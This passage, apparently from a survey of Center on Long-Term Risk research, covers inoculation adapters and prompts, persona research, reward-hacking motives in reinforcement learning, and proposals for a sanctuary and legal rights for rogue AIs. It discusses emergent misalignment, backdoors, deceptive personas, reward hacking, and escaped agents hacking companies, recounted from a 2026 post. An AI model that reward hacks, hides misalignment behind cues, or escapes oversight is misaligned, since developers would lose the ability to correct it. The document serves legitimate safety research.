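2. Attach it to the model and freeze it. Then train a second adapter, the *task adapter*, on the real data, which show both traits.
3. Remove the inoculation adapter and deploy the model with the task adapter alone.

During the second step, the combined model already has the undesired trait, so training puts less pressure on the task adapter to learn it. First-step adapters trained on conversations unrelated to the real data worked about as well as those trained on closely matched ones, so one adapter could serve for many tasks.

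Riché and colleagues checked that the adapter's content matters. A frozen adapter filled with random weights had about the same result as ordinary training. One that carried the wrong trait somewhat weakened both the desired and the undesired trait, which looks like conditionalization again, with the adapter in place of the honey fact. The effect of inoculation can't be explained only by the prompt telling the model that bad behaviour is acceptable in this context, because an adapter contains no such message.

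The plain adapter is fully on throughout the task training, and the model can come to depend on it even for the desired trait. The two gated variants are meant to reduce this loss. An ordinary adapter turns the model's internal state *x* into a correction *BAx*, where *A* and *B* are small matrices of weights. The *gated* adapter produces *B*(*g* ⊙ *Ax*) instead, where *g* is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, computed separately for each word or word fragment, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The gates start half open and learn 30 times as fast as the task adapter, so they can learn early in training when the undesired trait is needed. The *complementary-gated* variant also multiplies the task adapter's part by 1 − *g*, so the task adapter contributes less when the inoculation adapter contributes more.

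The team compared all three with inoculation prompting and three other methods. *Preventative steering* pushes the model's internal activity towards the undesired trait during training. *Concept ablation fine-tuning* blocks the directions in that activity that represent the trait. *KL regularization* penalizes the model for drifting from its original behaviour on neutral text. The tests covered nine setups and five model families. The undesired traits included flattery, hate speech and emergent misalignment. The desired traits, such as citing academic sources, were meant to carry over to new situations, so a method could not score well just by stopping the model from learning.

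| Adapter | Suppressing the undesired trait | Keeping the desired trait | Backdoors found in three setups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Strongest | Less than inoculation prompting or preventative steering | No new ones |
| Gated | Stronger than preventative steering | About the same as preventative steering | A few weak ones |
| Complementary-gated | About the same as preventative steering | About the same as ordinary training on the mixed data | Several, but weaker than with inoculation prompting |

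On average, the adapters offered better combinations of suppression and retention than the four other methods, but results varied a lot between setups and the confidence intervals are too wide to show how large the gain is. The choice of setups favoured the adapters, since three of the nine used traits that prompts could not reliably draw out, which is where inoculation prompting is weakest. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering had an advantage in the four setups on emergent misalignment, because the team used the best result from three prompts for these methods but the first adapter they trained.

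One of those three hard setups shows most clearly what an adapter can do that a prompt can't. The training data were French answers written in a cipher that shifts the first letter of each word by seven places, the second by eight and so on, so that "bon" becomes "iww". The desired trait was speaking French and the undesired one was using the cipher. The model could not write in this cipher on request, so an inoculation prompt could not elicit it and failed to stop the model from learning it. With any of the three inoculation adapters, the model learned to speak French without reliably acquiring the cipher, even though it saw no ordinary French words during that training.

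The cipher was hard to learn even without protection. After 5,000 examples the decoded French scored close to 0, and after 50,000 it scored just above 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment therefore shows that an adapter can block the early stages of a new ability. A skill the model would otherwise master might be harder to block.

Finding no new backdoors with the plain adapter is encouraging, but the search could have missed any it wasn't designed to detect. The team also had an AI auditor hold 20 conversations with each of several trained models in two setups, looking for prompts that brought out harmful behaviour. The prompts it found did not make the plain or gated models significantly more misaligned than the original model. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence. Models trained with any of the methods could still show the undesired trait when someone directly asked for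 it.

### Stratified inoculation

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026), on which Riché is the last of ten authors, kept the prompts but changed which examples receive them. The paper starts from a gap in the training data. If every example is in French and capitals and includes a request for capitals, the data contain no French without that request and no lower-case answers under any other prompt. The data therefore don't determine which prompts should produce each trait.

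*Stratified inoculation prompting* fills this gap with a small set of clean examples, which show the desired trait without the undesired one. All other examples keep the inoculation prompt. The clean ones get varied prompts: ordinary requests to be helpful, irrelevant facts, instructions to do the opposite of the undesired trait, and instructions to disregard the inoculation prompt. In the setups Dymkiewicz and colleagues described in an August post, 250 clean examples, equal to 5% of the training set's size, were repeated to fill 1,250 of its 5,000 places.

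The September paper covers six pairs of traits, with three training runs per condition. Its main measure is *leakage*, how much of the undesired trait appears under prompts that don't ask for it. Leakage was lower than with ordinary inoculation in every setup, and on average the models kept more of the desired trait. Emergent misalignment was also lower in all three setups involving harmful advice.

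Repetition explains only part of this advantage. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated the same clean examples just as often but gave them the inoculation prompt, the results were better than with ordinary inoculation but worse than with the stratified version. Models trained on the few clean examples alone kept much less of the desired trait, and training them for longer to compensate badly reduced the quality of their answers. In August, with five setups, the stratified version had reduced leakage to the level of models trained on a full set of clean data. In September, with six setups, average leakage remained above that level.

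The method depends on identifying which examples are clean. Giving a clean example the inoculation prompt did little harm, but treating a flawed example as clean increased leakage substantially, because the model then saw the undesired trait under ordinary prompts. Developers should therefore inoculate any example they are unsure about. This may leave very few clean examples, but repeating them reduced leakage even when they made up only 1% of the data.

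Selective inoculation predates this paper. In 2025 Tan and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of Spanish and French answers, with an inoculation prompt on the Spanish half only. The model then reliably answered in French. In April 2026 other researchers tested the idea on datasets in which half the answers were malicious, flattering or made up. Inoculating only the bad half suppressed those traits about as well as inoculating everything. It also preserved more of the desired trait when that trait was writing in capitals, but made almost no difference when the trait was citing sources.

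Those researchers left their clean examples under the model's ordinary prompt. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested a similar arrangement and found that a single neutral prompt for the clean examples helped on both counts. Varied prompts reduced leakage further. For one trait, a poetic style, the single prompt led to more leakage than inoculating everything did. Varying the prompts seems to be the more important addition, since selective inoculation alone was already known to help.

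*Don't Inoculate Everything* appeared a few days after *Inoculate Everything* (2026), a post that argues for giving a model a description of its context for every piece of text it learns to produce, including any doubts about how the text was labelled. Despite their titles, the two proposals seem compatible, and the post's author thinks that several of the core ideas are similar. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also put a prompt on every example, and object only to using the same prompt each time.

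After stratified inoculation, the model still shows the undesired trait when someone asks for it. The paper offers two partial fixes. One is to include some answers without the trait under the inoculation prompt, which weakened that prompt's effect roughly in proportion to their share. The other is to tie the trait to a password that the developer can strip from users' messages before they reach the model. Other prompts then brought out much less of the trait, although in some setups the password alone still elicited part of it.

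Gautam, Shah and Africa (2026), in *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*, instead repaired the model afterwards. They collected about 200 answers that an inoculated model gave without its inoculation prompt, then trained the model to give the same answers with the prompt present. In models trained on reckless sports advice, misalignment under that prompt fell from 29–40% to nearly zero. When a reader asked whether this might teach a model to ignore its instructions, one of the team thought it might, at least for instructions to give harmful advice.

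Dymkiewicz and colleagues built their data so that each flawed answer had a matching clean version, but real data rarely separate so neatly. All three CLR studies also used only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates fixed examples. Companies also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things out and learns from rewards. Anthropic's researchers have reported that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% during reinforcement learning, but a prompt that requests bad behaviour can also lead the model to try more of it. Nobody has yet shown how well adapters or stratified prompts would work with reinforcement learning.

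## 2026: where AI motives come from, and a sanctuary for rogue AIs

Inoculation requires developers to know which trait they want to suppress. Riché and his colleagues have also asked why a model that learns one trait so often picks up others. Their posts on this mostly propose research, and most of the evidence in them comes from other people's experiments.

### Why CLR studies personas

The empirical team at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) used to concentrate on measuring traits that might make s-risks more likely, especially through conflict. In its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, the team explains that it now puts more effort into learning how such traits emerge and how to steer them. It also considers AI systems that might create suffering for reasons unrelated to conflict, so it pays more attention to spite, sadism and punitiveness. The team wanted a subject that would be useful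 in many scenarios, because it can't examine the future systems it worries about and doesn't see any single route to catastrophe as especially likely.

It chose personas, which *A Case for Model Persona Research* (Warncke, Riché and Tan, 2025) defines loosely as collections of correlated propensities. In human writing, a character who cheats customers probably also lies to friends. A model that learns to predict such writing learns these correlations. If developers then train it to show a few of the traits, it may show the rest. On this view, training a model on insecure code brings out a character who would also give dangerous medical advice.

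The simplest evidence comes from experiments that don't involve morality. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, trained a model to have a "persona" that writes a particular set of passwords, then fine-tuned it to output some of them. The model began to output the others as well. In another experiment, researchers used synthetic documents to introduce a reward-seeking persona, then trained the model on some of that persona's traits. Untrained traits appeared too. Both results show that training a model on part of a persona can bring out the rest, at least when researchers have put the persona there themselves.

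Personas might help where direct training fails. A model *reward hacks* when it earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. To train a model never to do this, developers would need tasks without such flaws, which are hard to build. A stable honest persona might carry over to the tasks that do have flaws. If alignment fails anyway, Warncke and colleagues would prefer the resulting AI to be indifferent rather than malicious, and not space-faring. Riché's "Plan B" had the same aim in 2025.

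They describe the programme as a bit of a bet that the first powerful systems will resemble today's. If heavy training pushes all capable systems towards the same propensities, their starting personas may not matter much.

### Three proposed experiments

In *Concrete Research Ideas on AI Personas*, Warncke, Riché and Tan (2026) list projects for possible collaborators and warn that they haven't looked hard for flaws in most of them.

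One is a "reverse Turing test", in which an AI talks to several candidates, human or AI, and has to work out which is its twin. The researchers then study how it does this. A model that asks about values presumably thinks its values are distinctive, while one that asks about facts or phrasing may not. The test matters for safety because copies of a model can carry out a complicated plan together only if each has a coherent idea of its own goals and abilities. Picking the right twin wouldn't be enough to show that a model has such an idea, since it could recognize its own style without knowing anything about its goals.

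Another project puts two personas in one model. Developers sometimes want the skills in a dataset that also teaches bad behaviour. They could train a "misaligned persona" on that data and use only the aligned one, but this requires skills, and not propensities, to transfer between personas. To test this, a blue team would train the model on data known to cause misalignment, and a red team would try to elicit it. The separation would have worked if the red team failed and the aligned persona had gained the skills. If the red team succeeded, the blue team would only have hidden the misalignment behind a cue, as with the backdoors that inoculation can leave. In a variant, the red team trains a deceptive persona and checks whether it can have thoughts that the blue team's persona can't access.

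The third concerns inconsistent training data. Suppose one team wrote a company's older chat examples and another wrote its examples of harmless behaviour. A model trained on both has to infer which kind of author it is supposed to be. Warncke and colleagues suspect that this tension leads to strange or conditional behaviour. A commenter expected the model to learn two personas and switch between them easily, because language models are best at keeping many characters straight. Prompts that fit both teams' data equally well could help test these views. Answers that waver between the two characters would support Warncke and colleagues. Clean switching would support the commenter, though it would still be a problem for a company that thought it was training one character.

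### Which motives get reinforced

Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* that during reinforcement learning, a model explores both what it does and why it does it, including how it perceives itself at the time. By "motivations" they mean internal features that characterize the writer more than the situation and that affect how the model behaves in new situations. The term doesn't refer to felt desires.

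Suppose a coding task has a faulty test that a model can pass without solving the problem. In some attempts, the model exploits the fault while seeing itself as trying to help in a confusing environment. In others, it does the same thing while seeing itself as having found an exploit. Both get the same score, so the scoring doesn't distinguish between the two motives. Training strengthens whichever motive was active when the model scored well. If the model nearly always saw itself as having found an exploit, it may become an exploiter in other settings too. Training can't strengthen a motive that never comes up, however good it would have been.

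Riché and colleagues see an opportunity to change the motive behind the exploit. Blocking the exploit cuts the model off from reward, so training will push it to find a way around the block, perhaps by deceiving developers. Changing the motive need not reduce reward, so there should be less pressure to undo it. Developers could try to change the motive by using prompts (such as inoculation prompting), discarding attempts that show unwanted motives, steering the model's internal activity, or giving it a way to report that a task is broken.

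Riché and colleagues expect AI companies to neglect this. Companies have strong commercial reasons to help their models find effective actions, but they only need the models' motives to be consistent enough to keep training stable and products reliable. Riché and colleagues also hope the method would keep a model's values sound when a developer deliberately trains it to compete or seek power. This goal is more uncomfortable, because making such training safer could also encourage developers to do it.

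The evidence they cite is indirect. Emergent misalignment largely disappears when the training data present the bad behaviour as educational. In Anthropic's experiments with reinforcement learning, inoculation prompts changed how models generalized even when their behaviour in training stayed the same. Both results suggest that a model's view of its own behaviour affects how it generalizes, but both interventions also change the text the model trains on, so part of the effect may be conditionalization.

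A third result comes closer to separating motives from actions. Models trained only on correct outcomes can still become more prone to reward hacking if the reasoning behind those outcomes contains thoughts about exploits. Since the outcomes were correct, something in the reasoning must have carried over. But the model also learns to produce its written reasoning, so it may have learned to write about exploits, which then made it more likely to use them.

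Riché and colleagues also appeal to the "persona selection model", in which Anthropic describes a language model as simulating a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the AI behaves. The theory fits many observations, but it may hold less well after very heavy reinforcement learning, which could create goals that don't belong to any persona. Riché and colleagues call the evidence as a whole "suggestive rather than decisive".

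A better experiment would keep actions and rewards the same and vary only how the model perceives itself. If the resulting models behaved alike in new situations, that would be strong evidence against the idea. The idea would also fail if models learned to rationalize, as people do, and kept describing their intentions as good while something else drove their behaviour. A commenter on the persona research ideas suggested a related test, which starts with a model that reinforcement learning has taught to cheat in every programming language. The model would then be trained to have an honest character, using examples only in Python or only from outside programming, and tested to see whether it still cheats in TypeScript. If it does, character training doesn't generalize very far to habits learned from reward.

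*Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests preparing a harmless kind of reward-seeking in advance, so that a model that learns to hack will most likely generalize towards it and not towards long-term power-seeking. Developers might then reduce hacking after training by satisfying this motivation. The plan is less ambitious than that of Riché's group, which would like the model to keep good motives even while it hacks, but it may be easier to achieve because it requires only that the bad motives be mild.

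Riché has also written a speculative post about agents that are trained together and reward or punish one another's behaviour.

### A sanctuary for rogue AIs

If training produces the wrong motives despite all this, an AI system might escape its developers' control. AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July, as Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of the same name.

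Another of Riché's posts proposes a sanctuary for rogue AIs, on the premise that by default they may be able to sustain themselves only through crime. Suppose ten systems escape and only five are willing to steal. Those five can pay for computing power and keep running, while the others run out of money or get shut down. All the surviving rogues are then criminals, though none of the ten changed its character. A sanctuary would give rogue AIs an alternative to crime and shutdown. The five that wouldn't steal could survive, and some of those that would have stolen might choose the sanctuary instead.

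The argument is about selection and incentives, and nobody has tested it. The summer's incidents fit the premise, since the agents hacked companies and tried to acquire resources. But they were also cooperating to cheat on their assigned tasks, and they had no sanctuary, so we can't tell from their behaviour what they would have done with one. The premise may also be too strong, because a rogue AI with a sympathetic human partner could perhaps earn money from ordinary online work.

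One worry is that a sanctuary would encourage AI systems to go rogue. *Model Amnesty Project*, an earlier proposal to offer amnesty to self-directed AIs that agree to obey the law, partly addresses this. To qualify, an AI must physically possess its own code and be able to maintain itself, so any AI that qualifies could probably go rogue already. But some of these AIs might stay put because they have nowhere good to go, and a sanctuary could give them a reason to leave.

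Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the numbers. If a sanctuary doubled the escapes in the example from ten to twenty, with the same mix of characters, ten systems would be willing to steal. At least five of them would have to choose the sanctuary to keep the number of criminals from rising. The mix would probably be better, because the extra escapes would come mostly from systems that wanted the sanctuary. Still, each extra escape would put another system outside its developers' supervision.

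The sanctuary would also do least about the most dangerous rogues. An AI with modest aims has good reason to accept its terms, but one that wants to take over the world does not, unless it plans to use the sanctuary as cover while it gathers resources. The sanctuary might still make dangerous rogues easier to find, since fewer harmless ones would be in hiding. It would need firm limits on what its residents could do. Riché considers letting a misaligned AI loose "strongly negative", so he presumably would not want a sanctuary from which one could expand freely. *Model Amnesty Project* would let humans keep such limits, for example on self-improvement.

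Other proposals would apply before an AI goes rogue. *Consider granting AIs freedom* recommends giving AIs legal freedoms so that they can pursue their goals openly and have less reason to deceive people or escape. This avoids rewarding escape, but people would give up some control over AIs that might never have escaped.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make the most developed case for legal rights. They expect human-level AI systems to have, by default, goals that conflict with ours, and they argue that current law makes violence between humans and AIs more likely. They would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue in tort for harm done to them. Humans and AIs could then make many small deals that benefit both, and each side would have more to lose from a fight because it would end this trade. The same rights would undermine the sanctuary's premise, since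 an AI that can be paid for its work doesn't need to steal. Salib and Goldstein don't consider rights a complete solution, and an AI strong enough to take what it wants would have less use for trade.

Several prominent people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, have objected that AI rights would make it harder to justify an off-switch. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that under US law even an AI with full legal personhood could be subject to a mandatory off-switch. Permanent deletion might be legally difficult, but in almost every case relevant to safety, the law would allow a reversible suspension that stores the system's weights and state. Suspension would also matter for the sanctuary argument, because an AI that cares about its survival has a strong reason to turn to crime if the alternative is deletion, and a weaker one if it can expect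 a safety review and perhaps reactivation.
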